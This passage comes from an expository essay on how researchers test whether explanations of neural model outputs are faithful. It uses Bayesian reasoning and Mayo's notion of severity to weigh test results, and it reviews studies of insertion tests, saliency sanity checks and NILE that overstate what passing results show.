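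Strange inputs can also leave a model's confidence too high. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) removed words from inputs, often until only one or two were left. The remaining text looked like nonsense, but the models were no less confident in their original answers. Such a model might stay confident after losing the words it had relied on, and a faithful map would then fail the comprehensiveness test.

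Researchers can check whether their edits produce inputs unlike the model's usual data. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) ran this check on an instruction-tuned version of the language model Gemma. Deleting or masking important words often produced such inputs, but replacing the words with text written by a second model did not.

Another remedy is to delete the important features from the training data too, then retrain the model so that it is used to the gaps. Lyu and colleagues report that image classifiers retrained this way still had decent accuracy with 90% of the input features removed. This suggests that some of the large drops in earlier erasure tests came from unusual inputs. But the retrained model is not the one whose output needed explaining. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) adds that the method can't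 distinguish an unfaithful explanation from redundant data. If other words in the reviews also signal a positive opinion, a retrained classifier can do well without "great", even if the original relied on it.

### Is refutation too easy?

Even if every auxiliary assumption were true, a failed test might tell us little. Because explanations lose information, Jacovi and Goldberg expect, by the pigeonhole principle, that every method will be unfaithful on some inputs.

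There are only about a million ways for a saliency map to mark each word of a 20-word review as important or unimportant, but there are vastly more possible reviews. If the model processes the reviews in more different ways than there are maps, then by the pigeonhole principle at least two of those processes must share a map, which can't fully describe both.

However, a description can be incomplete without being false. "The model relied on 'great'" could be true of two reviews that the model processes differently in other respects. The pigeonhole argument shows that simple explanations leave things out, but this makes counterexamples inevitable only if leaving something out counts as unfaithful. Under a looser standard, whether every method has counterexamples is an empirical question. Jacovi and Goldberg have some empirical support, since they cite many studies in which models behave erratically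 in ways a simple explanation would miss.

Even where counterexamples are inevitable, the tests can still be informative. If one method is faithful on 99% of inputs and another on 10%, we can try both on 500 randomly chosen inputs, using an ideal test that catches every unfaithful explanation and never fails a faithful one. The better method has about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of failing at least once. We will almost certainly find that neither method is always faithful, which barely helps us choose between them. But the better method should fail about 5 times and the worse one about 450 times. The problem is therefore the claim that a method is always faithful. By counting failures, we can use the same test to assess the more useful claim that it is usually faithful.

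Real tests also produce false alarms when their auxiliary assumptions fail, which makes failure counts harder to interpret. Strange inputs might explain all 5 of the better method's failures. The other method's 450 failures would be much harder to excuse. To maintain that it was faithful on 90% of the 500 inputs, a defender could accept only 50 failures as genuine and would have to show that the other 400 were false alarms.

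A single counterexample can still matter when someone needs a guarantee. An auditor who treats low attention to "he" and "she" as proof that a model ignores gender is assuming that words with low attention never affect the output. The occupation model refutes that assumption, even if such models are rare.

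## How much does a passed test show?

Lyu and colleagues are right that passing more tests should raise our confidence in a method, as long as unfaithful methods tend to fail those tests. If unfaithful methods usually pass them too, even many passes may be very weak evidence that a method is faithful.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital wants to use an explanation method and thinks, before testing it, that there is a 30% chance it is faithful enough for the job. A faithful method passes the hospital's test 95% of the time and wrongly fails the other 5% because of things like strange inputs. An unfaithful method passes 60% of the time.

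Out of 1,000 such methods, 300 would be faithful, and 285 of those would pass. Of the 700 unfaithful methods, 420 would pass. That makes 705 passes, of which 285 belong to faithful methods, so a pass raises the probability that the hospital's method is faithful from 0.30 to about 0.40. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(faithful | pass) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 0.40

Only 15 of the 295 failures would be faithful methods, so a failure lowers the probability that a method is faithful to about 0.05. The table shows how that probability changes with different evidence.

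| Evidence | Probability that the method is faithful |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.30 |
| One failure | 0.05 |
| One pass | 0.40 |
| One pass, if only 5% of unfaithful methods pass | 0.89 |
| Five independent passes of tests as weak as the first | 0.81 |
| Five passes of weak tests that share one blind spot | 0.40 |

A single pass is much stronger evidence of faithfulness when unfaithful methods rarely pass. If only 5% of them do, 35 unfaithful methods pass alongside the 285 faithful ones, so a method that passes has a 285/320, or about 89%, chance of being faithful. The hospital would need seven independent passes of the weak test to reach the same probability.

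Passing five independent weak tests is stronger evidence than passing one. About 232 of the 300 faithful methods would pass all five (300 × 0.95^5), compared with about 54 of the 700 unfaithful ones (700 × 0.60^5). But independence is a strong assumption. It means that an unfaithful method that has passed four tests is no more likely than any other unfaithful method to pass the fifth.

Suppose instead that all five tests miss the same kind of unfaithful explanation and raise the same false alarms. Any method that passes one test then passes them all, so the last four results add nothing and the probability stays at 0.40. If the tests miss the same kind of unfaithful explanation but their false alarms are independent, the probability falls to about 0.36, because only 232 faithful methods pass all five tests, compared with 420 unfaithful ones.

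Real tests can share weaknesses in this way. Lyu and colleagues describe a test that checks whether the input words that matter for a model's answer also matter for its written explanation. The test uses gradients to decide which words matter, but many gradient-based methods are unreliable. Two tests that relied on the same gradients could both give wrong results because of the same error.

The probability that a method is faithful after it passes a test also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who gave the method a 5% chance of being faithful would raise that to only 50% after it passed the stronger test.

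### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a theory of evidence around how likely a test is to expose a false claim, which she calls severity, a term she takes from Popper. In *Severe Testing* (2019), she says that a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false.

*Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (2019), the opening of Mayo's book on statistical inference, describes the worst case as "bad evidence, no test", where the data agree with the claim but the procedure was almost certain to produce that agreement and had little chance of finding any flaws. Mayo also distinguishes probable claims from well-tested ones. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before about 2012, when they came to regard its existence as well tested.

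Severity is easiest to see when we can calculate how often a false claim would pass. *Severity* (2019), another excerpt from the book, uses the statistician R. A. Fisher's experiment with Muriel Bristol-Roach, who said she could taste whether the milk had gone into her cup before the tea. She identified every cup correctly. Getting 9 cups out of 16 right would have been poor evidence of her ability, because someone guessing would do at least that well about 40% of the time.

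We can calculate the 40% because guessing is like tossing a coin. But we can't describe unfaithful explanations so simply, because one might be random words, a copy of the input or a sensible story about the wrong feature. These would pass a given test at very different rates, and the hospital's 60% has to average over them. Estimating that figure would require models whose reasoning researchers already know.

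The same excerpt shows how several imperfect tests can give a strong result. Mayo imagines weighing herself on three scales before and after a trip. All three show that she has gained at least four pounds, and all three register an extra three pounds when she picks up three one-pound books. It would be a strange coincidence if the scales all weighed the books correctly but weighed her wrongly. Mayo contrasts this with a tower of stones that collapses if one stone fails. Five faithfulness tests are more like the tower if they all depend on one doubtful assumption.

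### Severity depends on the claim

In *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)*, Mayo (2022) says that severity describes how well a particular claim has been tested by a particular test and its data, so it is a mistake to call a test severe by itself, as people often do. Severity also depends on how researchers obtained the result. In her example, a drug company's trial finds no benefit, and the chief executive tells the analysts to keep trying different groups of patients and different measures of lung function until something looks positive. This search was likely to produce a positive result even if the drug did nothing.

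The same thing can happen with faithfulness tests. With the hospital's invented numbers, an unfaithful method has a 99% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests (1 − 0.40^5). If someone ran all five and reported only a pass, that result would be almost no test of the claim that the method is faithful.

Mayo wouldn't accept the hospital's probabilities as a measure of severity, because they come from comparing hypotheses. A claim can do well in such a comparison just because its rival is terrible. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who defend a Bayesian account of severity, argue that a single white swan can stringently test the claim that 90% of swans are white, if the alternative is that all swans are black. Mayo thinks it's silly to treat one white swan as good evidence for that claim.

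Her objection matters for explanations because a test may rule out one kind of unfaithfulness and miss another. Suppose the only alternative to faithfulness the hospital considers is that the method writes random words, and that such a method would pass an insertion test 1% of the time. A pass would raise the probability of faithfulness from 0.30 to 0.98. But if the alternative is that the method copies the whole input, and so always passes, a pass would lower the probability slightly, to 0.29. Bayesians can include both alternatives in the calculation, but only if they have thought of them.

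Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, recommend severe tests for research into the mechanisms inside AI models. They want researchers to ask how likely their method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent. Their main example is how a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Someone might propose that particular layers retrieve facts about France. Vilas and colleagues say that this proposal should at least predict different results for the trained model than for an untrained one. They also want researchers to check whether another plausible mechanism would predict the same results, and they suggest trying methods on systems whose design is known.

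*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies Mayo's idea to testing whether an algorithm predicts what it is supposed to predict. Its test is designed to detect, with high probability, algorithms that don't.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose an explanation method passes all 300 random trials of an insertion test. If it failed 1% of the time, the chance of no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. We can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%.

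This assumes that the trials are independent and that the inputs are a random sample of those we care about. Results from three hundred film reviews provide little evidence about medical records, or about reviews that someone has written to cause a failure.

The 1% is also an upper limit on the rate of test failures, not on the share of explanations that are unfaithful. Suppose each unfaithful explanation has a 40% chance of failing the test, and faithful ones never fail. A failure rate of 1% would then mean that 2.5% of explanations were unfaithful. If unfaithful explanations had only a 1% chance of failing, the same failure rate would mean that all of them were unfaithful.

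The 300 passes therefore severely test the claim that the method rarely fails this test on these inputs. How severely they test its faithfulness depends on how often unfaithful explanations would fail the same test.

### The T5 experiments

In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues ran experiments that show how many inputs can go untested. They used T5-base, a Google language model that is small by today's standards, to build four systems that gave both answers and explanations. Two systems used a single model for both tasks, and two used separate models. In each pair, one system used the predicted answer when writing its explanation, and the other didn't.

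They ran the insertion test on three datasets: e-SNLI's sentence pairs, CoS-E's common-sense questions, and ComVE, which asks the model to pick which of two sentences contradicts common sense.

The reconstruction test, which builds a new input from the stated reasons, worked differently for each dataset. Many e-SNLI explanations follow a template such as "X is the same as Y", so the researchers used X and Y as the new pair of sentences. For ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence with the model's explanation. One system correctly rejected "Monkeys have long necks" in favour of "Giraffes have long necks", and explained that "Monkeys have short necks." But when it had to choose between "Monkeys have short necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", it rejected its own explanation. The researchers couldn't find a way to rebuild inputs for CoS-E.

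The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four systems, as percentages of all test inputs. The insertion results are for random words only.

| Dataset | Failed insertion test | Inputs rebuilt | Failed reconstruction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 20.2–23.5% | 39.5–44.9% | 7.7–9.7% |
| CoS-E | 33.0–41.6% | None | Not tested |
| ComVE | 25.5–31.1% | 100% | 22.7–40.3% |

Fewer than 10% of the e-SNLI explanations failed the reconstruction test, but most were never tested, because the researchers could rebuild inputs for only about 40–45% of the dataset. Among the explanations that were tested, between 17% and 24% failed, depending on the system. We can't assume that the rest would have failed at the same rate, because explanations that fit a template may differ from those that don't.

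The insertion test has a similar gap. For the system that used one model and explained its answer without taking that answer into account, inserting random words changed the answer on 38.85% of e-SNLI inputs. The explanation left out the inserted word in 60.38% of those cases, which gives a failure rate of 23.46% over all inputs. The remaining 76.54% consists of about 15% where the explanation mentioned the inserted word and about 61% where no random word changed the answer, so the test couldn't check the explanation.

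As on CoS-E, searching harder exposed more failures. For the same system, the trained network found unfaithful explanations for 26.15% of e-SNLI inputs, and the two searches together found them for 34.63%. (An earlier version of the paper gave 34.15% for the trained network alone.)

### Is a failed search evidence of faithfulness?

Atanasova and colleagues write that if their search finds few counterexamples, this "could be seen as evidence of the faithfulness" of the model's explanations. They are right to be cautious, because the result also depends on how well the search performs.

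Finding few counterexamples is evidence that a model's explanations are faithful if two conditions hold. The search has to insert words that change the model's answer often enough to test its explanations, and unfaithful explanations have to be likely to omit those words. A search that almost never changed the answer would find almost no counterexamples whether or not the explanations were faithful. That result would suggest a bad search, though it could also mean that the model's answers are hard to change.

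Researchers can check the first condition by reporting how often the answer changed, as Atanasova and colleagues did. A result like "the answer changed on 4,000 of 10,000 inputs, and the explanation mentioned the inserted word in 3,900 of those cases" would be much more informative than a failure rate of 1% alone.

The second condition is harder to check, because the test only looks for the presence of a word. One of the researchers read 800 explanations and found none that paraphrased the inserted word, so the automatic search wasn't wrongly failing explanations for using a synonym. But this check didn't measure how often an explanation mentions the right word for the wrong reason.

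A faithful explanation might also fail the test for two other reasons. An inserted word might change the answer by making the model focus on a different part of the input. The researchers thought this was rare but left it for future work. They also acknowledge that an explanation might omit the inserted word but correctly describe other factors that contributed to the answer.

None of the four systems came close to passing every test on any dataset, so we learn more from the experiments about failures than about how to interpret a pass.

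### Passing by repeating the input

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) set out to fix a weakness in the insertion test. Explanations that copy the whole input are certain to pass it, so their passes are no evidence of faithfulness.

Simulation tests can have the same problem. In some of them, an observer reads the explanation of an output and tries to predict that output. Lyu and colleagues note that the explanation could simply be the answer. It could also contain a subtler clue. In tasks like e-SNLI, explanations that contain "not" usually go with the answer "contradiction", so an observer could do well by looking for that word and ignoring the reasons.

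Siegel and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should mention influential words more often than words that make little difference, a standard meant to stop copying from succeeding. Their test therefore uses many inserted words, including ones that don't change the model's answer, and measures how much each affects the model.

The original insertion test only asks whether the model's top answer changed. In a task with two possible answers, a word that moved one answer's probability from 49% to 51% would count as influential, while one that moved it from 1% to 49% wouldn't. Siegel and colleagues instead measure the total shift in the model's probabilities, called the total variation distance:

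TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is the probability of answer x before the insertion, and Q(x) is its probability afterwards. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to answers that previously had none. The small shift in the example gives a distance of 0.02, and the large one gives 0.48.

In one e-SNLI example, the text described three people in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the model had to decide whether the horses were scrawny. Adding "joyous" before "horses" produced a distance of 0.7. The new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The explanation mentions a word that had a large effect, so this example counts in the model's favour, even though joyous horses can be scrawny.

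The final score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is higher when the explanations mention influential words and leave out the others. Copying the input no longer earns a high score, because if every explanation mentions the inserted word, there is no variation to correlate with the distance and the score is undefined.

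The score also has a clear chance level. Explanations that mention words regardless of their influence should score about 0, just as the tea drinker should get about half the cups right by guessing. Siegel and colleagues note that the original test has no obvious chance level, since its unfaithfulness rate is 100% for empty explanations and 0% for explanations that copy the input.

### What the probabilities revealed

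Siegel and colleagues ran both tests on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of language models. They gave each model 20 examples with human-written explanations, then asked it to answer and explain new questions. They used the datasets e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA. ECQA contains common-sense questions with more detailed explanations than those in CoS-E. To avoid very unnatural sentences, they had a Llama model rate how sensible the random insertions were and kept only the top 20%.

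These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, when it gave its answer before its explanation.

| Dataset | Unfaithful on the insertion test (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations look best on the original test, but their correlation is the lowest, only a little above 0. Siegel and colleagues suggest this is because the explanations are long and repeat much of the question. The explanations often mention a word that changed the answer, but they almost as often mention one that made little difference. Most of the model's apparent success on ECQA came from something close to copying, though this wasn't a deliberate attempt to cheat the test.

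The e-SNLI result is better evidence that the explanations contain some information about what influenced the model. A method that ignored influence would be unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.411 over thousands of examples. With the same prompting, the two smaller models scored 0.245 and 0.227 on e-SNLI, and their unfaithfulness rates on the original test were 32.5% and 39.4%. But there is no agreed score above which explanations count as faithful, and we can't tell from a dataset's correlation which of its explanations to trust.

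The results may also depend on the 20 human-written examples, because a model that copies their style will mention more words if the examples are long. Siegel and colleagues warn that the examples could affect faithfulness as much as the choice of model does. The metric requires the model's answer probabilities, which people who can only exchange text with the model may not have.

The new metric shares some of the original test's blind spots. It inserts only single adjectives and adverbs, doesn't recognise synonyms, and doesn't check what the explanation says about the inserted word. "The horses are joyous, so they are made of wood" would score the same as the real explanation. A method could do well by detecting which words affected the answer and then inventing a reason for each. A good score is stronger evidence than before because it is harder to get by copying, but the metric still tests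 only which words an explanation mentions.

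## How have papers overstated passing results?

Researchers often judged early saliency methods by how good their maps looked. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, notes that the inventors of several popular methods offered no quantitative evaluation. The weight randomisation test, introduced in 2018, gave researchers a check that was easy to run and produced something close to a pass or a fail. By 2019, a paper was advertising a pass in its title.

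### What the randomisation tests found

Adebayo and colleagues randomised weights in stages, from the output layer back towards the input, and compared the saliency map with the original after each step. This took 17 steps in Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. In a second version of the test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged.

They also ran a test in which they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8, and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the training images right. The network could reach that accuracy only by memorising the training images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method produces the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map can't show what the properly trained network learned about images and their labels.

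The table shows what happened when they randomised the weights.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How quickly the output changes with the pixel | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of regions | Map changed |
| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
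| Guided GradCAM | The GradCAM score times the Guided Backpropagation score | Almost no change |
| Gradient × input | The gradient times the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | The average gradient on the way from a baseline image, times the distance moved | Mixed |

In the two mixed results, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had lost their learned weights. The rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost immediately when the researchers kept the plus and minus signs, but the maps still looked similar by that measure when they ignored the signs. The similarity comes from multiplying by the input. A black pixel has the value 0, so its score is 0 whatever the gradient is, and a white digit on a black background keeps its shape even when the gradients are random. Whether integrated gradients passes therefore depends on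 how we measure similarity.

Adebayo and colleagues drew their conclusions mainly from the failures. They argued that a method that ignores the model can't help debug it, and they compared the failing methods to an edge detector, which traces outlines in a photograph without using a model. They said gradients and GradCAM passed, but didn't call either faithful. They hoped their paper would lead to better evaluation of new methods, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

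"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" is less careful about the methods that failed its tests than about those that passed. It describes some widely used methods as "independent of both the data the model was trained on, and the model parameters", a general claim based on a few image classifiers and three datasets.

### A title that advertises a pass

In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) tried to fix gradient × input by making the possible labels compete for pixels. A network that classifies handwritten digits gives each of the ten digits a raw score, called a logit, and picks the digit with the highest one. Gradient × input can produce a map of pixel scores for any of the ten digits. In some networks, the scores in each map add up exactly to that digit's logit, so Gupta and Arora treat a pixel's score as a measure of how much it supports the digit.

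Suppose the network classifies an image as a 3, and one pixel contributes 0.5 to the logit for 3 but 0.8 to the logit for 7. The pixel supports 7 more strongly, so the new method removes it from the map for 3. The method keeps a pixel with a positive score only if no other digit has a higher score at that pixel, and a pixel with a negative score only if no other digit has a lower one.

With random weights, no label has an advantage. Gupta and Arora estimate that each pixel then drops out of the map with probability 1 − 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of labels. That is 90% for ten digits and 99.9% for ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so the map is almost blank. In a trained network, the chosen label's logit is often two to four times as large as the others, so more of the pixels stay in the map.

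Gupta and Arora's experiments matched this account. When they randomised any layer, the outline of a bird vanished from the maps made by gradient × input with competition, but remained in those made by ordinary gradient × input. Adding competition to layer-wise relevance propagation removed much of the outline, but not all of it. They judged these results by looking at the maps.

The title is accurate, and it would be unfair to call the paper an overstatement, because it doesn't claim that the method is faithful. The abstract proposes "a simple fix to existing saliency methods that helps them pass sanity checks". The conclusion says only that the fix may improve the maps, and suggests that researchers devise subtler checks.

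However, a pass is weaker evidence when someone has designed the method to pass. The paper's theory section explains why competition is "aggressive enough to zero out enough pixels to help pass sanity checks". Removing pixels that support every label makes sense, since they reveal little about why the network chose one. But a method can also produce blank maps for bad reasons. For example, a program could trace the edges in a photograph when the model is more than 50% confident, and otherwise return a blank image. A model with random weights will rarely be that confident in any one of 1,000 labels, so the program would usually pass the weight test even though it only ever traces edges.

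### "High quality explanations that pass sanity checks"

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues extended both tests to object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name the object. They explained the outputs of three detectors (EfficientDet-D0, SSD and Faster R-CNN) with Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients, and a version of each that averages the maps from noisy copies of the image.

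According to one caption, EfficientDet-D0 "provides high quality explanations that pass sanity checks", and according to the abstract, this detector is "the most interpretable method independent of the saliency method". The experiments don't support either claim.

For the weight test, the researchers looked at maps for 15 randomly chosen images and scored six visual features, such as whether the map from a randomised detector resembled a tracing of edges and whether its texture had changed. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with all four methods, SSD scored 5, and Faster R-CNN scored 1 or 5. A single favourable feature was enough for a pass. Because all six features describe what happens to a map when the weights are random, and not whether the original map was right, a high score can't show that an explanation is high-quality.

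The paper is also inconsistent about which detectors passed. According to the results section, all the methods pass the weight test, but several captions list Faster R-CNN as failing it. The paper concludes that only EfficientDet-D0's explanations "pass both data and weight randomization checks". But it describes the data test for a different detector, a version of SSD trained to find marine debris, and reports that none of the methods failed on it.

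As the paper explains, Guided Backpropagation passed on EfficientDet-D0 because this detector has no ReLUs. Guided Backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only at these components, where it discards negative values. Without them, it behaves like the gradient method, which Adebayo and colleagues had already found to pass. The result is therefore weak evidence about Guided Backpropagation on other models.

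Padmanabhan and colleagues stress that results depend on both the model and the explanation method, and that researchers should test every combination. In their limitations paragraph, they write that they used few images because the maps take so long to compute, and they call the work "a limited view on this problem". The caption and abstract omit those limits.

### When the failures passed

Guided Backpropagation had already passed on a network with ReLUs when the task was changed. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld argue that the original experiments confused the effects of the model and the task. Each image in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, contains only a digit, so even a network with random weights might respond mainly to the digit. Correct maps of the random and trained networks would then both highlight it, so a method that described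 both networks perfectly would fail.

Their revised test considers several tasks at once. Write S(*x*; M) for the map that a method produces for image *x* and model M. M*ₜ* is a network trained on task *t*, and M′ is a network with random weights. The effect of the model on the map is then:

Λ(*x*) = Σ*ₜ* [S(*x*; M*ₜ*) − S(*x*; M′)] · Pr(T = *t* | X = *x*)

Each difference is weighted by how probable the task is, given the image. In one experiment, the first task was ordinary digit recognition. For the second, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of about half the digits, and the network had to identify the incomplete ones. If the two tasks are equally common, an image of a whole digit is twice as likely to come from the first, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

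Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same map for the random network as for the digit recogniser, so the first difference was close to 0. But its map for the network that looked for missing halves was clearly different. That difference counts for a third of the total, so the total is non-zero and Guided Backpropagation passes.

They got a similar result with pairs of photographs. Each image put an object from one group of five classes beside an object from another group, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and the correct label always came from the first group. The trained network chose the correct label about 77% of the time. In the examples shown, both Guided Backpropagation and the ordinary gradient highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both objects for the random network.

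Yona and Greenfeld examined only two methods, on small tasks they made up, and showed their results mainly through example images. This evidence is still enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation always ignores the model. But their revision makes the test easier to pass, because a method can pass by showing a clear difference on one task even if it shows none on the others. They acknowledge that the condition "may be too weak to provide meaningful distinctions" between methods.

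The object-detector study misreports this work. It lists the ordinary gradient, which it calls "vanilla" backpropagation, among the methods that failed in 2018 and passed the revised test, but the gradient passed both times.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) also criticizes the test, specifically the version that starts with the output layer. Looking back a year later, Chaszczewicz concludes that a sanity check is "not a task-independent indicator of the saliency method's validity", whether the method passes or fails.

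Chaszczewicz finds the same pattern in research on saliency maps, attention, and methods for explaining networks that process graphs. Researchers present a method in a simple setting, and more thorough tests then reveal its limits. Further tests give conflicting results, and nobody can say which version of the method suits which task. She chose these three cases as illustrations and says her paper is not a survey, so it doesn't show that every explanation method follows this pattern.

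### Scoring well on erasure

Researchers can also design methods that do well on erasure tests. Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues built one called SHAPE to show that two such tests are unreliable (*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, 2024). The deletion test removes an image's pixels in order of importance and tracks the model's probability for its original answer. A steep fall gives a small area under the curve, which counts as good. The insertion test adds the pixels back in the same order, and a large area counts as good.

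SHAPE hides random parts of the image, using 6,000 different masks. It scores each pixel by how much the model's output changes, on average, when that pixel is hidden. These are the mean results for a network called ResNet101:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.687 | 0.174 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.701 | 0.166 |
| RISE | 0.788 | 0.150 |
| SHAPE | 0.844 | 0.088 |

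SHAPE also beat GradCAM and GradCAM++ on two other networks, where it scored about the same as RISE. But most of its maps are scattered blotches that people can't interpret. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that SHAPE "fools causal metrics" and that evaluation needs human judgment.

This conclusion confuses plausibility with faithfulness. By the paper's own account, SHAPE's maps show which regions the model treats as important, which would make them faithful in at least one sense. The experiment shows that a map can score well and still be useless to a reader.

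A better reason to be cautious about SHAPE's scores is that the deletion test closely resembles the method itself. SHAPE ranks pixels by how the model's output changes when they are hidden, and the test measures how the output changes when they are removed, so a good score provides little new evidence.

### A necessary check and its new name

A paper can also overstate another paper's result. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) studied versions of T5-base that write an answer and an explanation together. A large model might learn to do the two tasks separately, so that its explanations have little to do with its answers. The paper introduced two tests for a connection between them.

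The first, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the answers and explanations break down at very different noise levels, they probably come from separate mechanisms. Asked what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason until the noise variance reached 20, when both turned into nonsense. Over the whole dataset, an early version of CoS-E, accuracy fell most sharply between variances of 15 and 20. The quality of the explanations, measured by how much they helped another model find the correct answer, was lowest at 20.

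The second test, feature importance agreement, uses gradients to find the input words that matter most to the answer. The researchers masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of these words, retrained the model, and checked whether this hurt its explanations more than masking random words did. They then did the reverse, masking the words that mattered most to the explanation and measuring the accuracy of the answers. The models passed in both directions on all the datasets.

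Wiegreffe and colleagues reported these passes carefully. They describe their work in the title as measuring association, and they write in the abstract that the results indicate the models' "potential for producing faithful free-text rationales". In the conclusion, they write that the models "pass a necessary sanity check" and that the tests address "only necessary and not sufficient properties".

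Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, describe the same result by saying that the explanations "pass their faithfulness tests". They repeat the caveat that the properties are necessary but not sufficient, so the whole paragraph shouldn't mislead anyone. But a reader who remembers only the phrase would remember a stronger claim than the original paper made.

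Parcalabescu and Frank found the result surprising and did not endorse it. They suspected that it came from "loosely defined thresholds" and from design choices that the researchers had neither justified well nor varied. The complaint about thresholds is fair. Robustness equivalence requires answers and explanations to be "similarly robust" to noise but sets no numerical threshold for similarity. Feature importance agreement requires the effect of masking to be "notably different from random", and a difference in one direction is enough to show agreement in that direction.

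Two unconnected models, one that answers the question and one that only explains the answer, might also pass. Enough noise makes a question unreadable to any model, and the word "hamburger" probably matters to both. Researchers could check by training the two models separately and running the same tests on the pair. If the pair passed, a pass by a single model would be weak evidence that its explanations are connected to its answers.

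### Faithful by design?

Some researchers claim that a system's explanations are faithful because of how they built the system. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), for example, use the phrase "with Faithful Natural Language Explanations" in the subtitle of *NILE*. Their system labels pairs of sentences like those in e-SNLI. For each pair, three language models each write an explanation for a different label (implication, contradiction or neutral). A final model reads the sentences and the explanations, scores each explanation, and returns the label with the highest score. The winning explanation seems bound to be faithful, because the system reaches its answer by choosing that explanation.

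Kumar and Talukdar noticed that the final model could avoid this by ignoring the reasons and working out the answer from the two sentences alone, because an explanation's phrasing can reveal its label, as "not" often does for contradictions. To prevent this, they also trained the final model to score the right explanation above randomly chosen explanations of the same type from other sentence pairs.

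They then compared NILE with NILE-NS, a version without the extra training. The table shows the percentage accuracy of one design of each.

| Input to the final model | NILE | NILE-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and explanations | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| Sentences only | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Explanations only | 46.1 | 69.4 |
| Sentences with another pair's explanations | 35.3 | 88.1 |

In the second row, accuracy falls to about chance without the explanations for both versions, but the design guarantees this drop. The final model scores each label from its explanation, so it can't tell the labels apart when all three explanations are missing. Mayo would call this no test at all, because the system would have passed whether or not it used the content of its explanations.

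In the third row, NILE-NS looks more faithful because its explanations are more informative on their own. But in the last row, NILE-NS lost only 3.5 percentage points when its explanations came from unrelated sentences, so it was barely using their content. Anyone who relied on the erasure scores would have picked the wrong version. Kumar and Talukdar deserve credit for running the extra test, and they conclude that such checks need to suit the task.

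NILE's pass on that test is weaker evidence than the fall from 91.3% to 35.3% suggests, because the extra training had taught it to reject randomly chosen explanations of the same type. It might reject them just by noticing that an explanation mentions a man in a suit when the sentences are about horses. Kumar and Talukdar concede that other biases could remain after the fix, and leave the search for them to future work. Their results support the claim that NILE's answers depend on whether an explanation fits the sentences. The abstract goes further and says that NILE produces labels "along with its faithful explanation".

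A stricter design would hide the sentences from the final model, so that it had to rely on the explanations. A version of NILE built this way got at most 88.1% of the test questions right, compared with 90.9% for the best version of the full system. Wiegreffe and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy on a later version of CoS-E. Even with explanations written by people, a model that saw only the explanation and the answer choices was right 68.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for one that also saw the question.

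The stricter design doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Kumar and Talukdar make this point about an earlier system in which one model wrote a single explanation and a second model chose a label from it alone. The first model had to work out the correct label to explain it, and its phrasing could then reveal that label to the second model. The second model might not have used the reasons in the explanation at all.

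Jacovi and Goldberg warned against such claims the same year: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." They wanted researchers to test these systems the same way as any other explanation method. Their example was attention, which some papers had treated as inherently interpretable before anyone tested it.

### Recurring slips

Most of these papers state their limits somewhere, usually in the conclusion or a limitations paragraph. The stronger claims tend to be in titles, abstracts and captions, which more people read. A handful of papers published between 2018 and 2024 can't show how common the problem is, but the same mistakes recur in them:

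- From "not refuted" to "faithful". NILE passed a check for one kind of bias, and the abstract called its explanations faithful. An accurate abstract would have named the bias.
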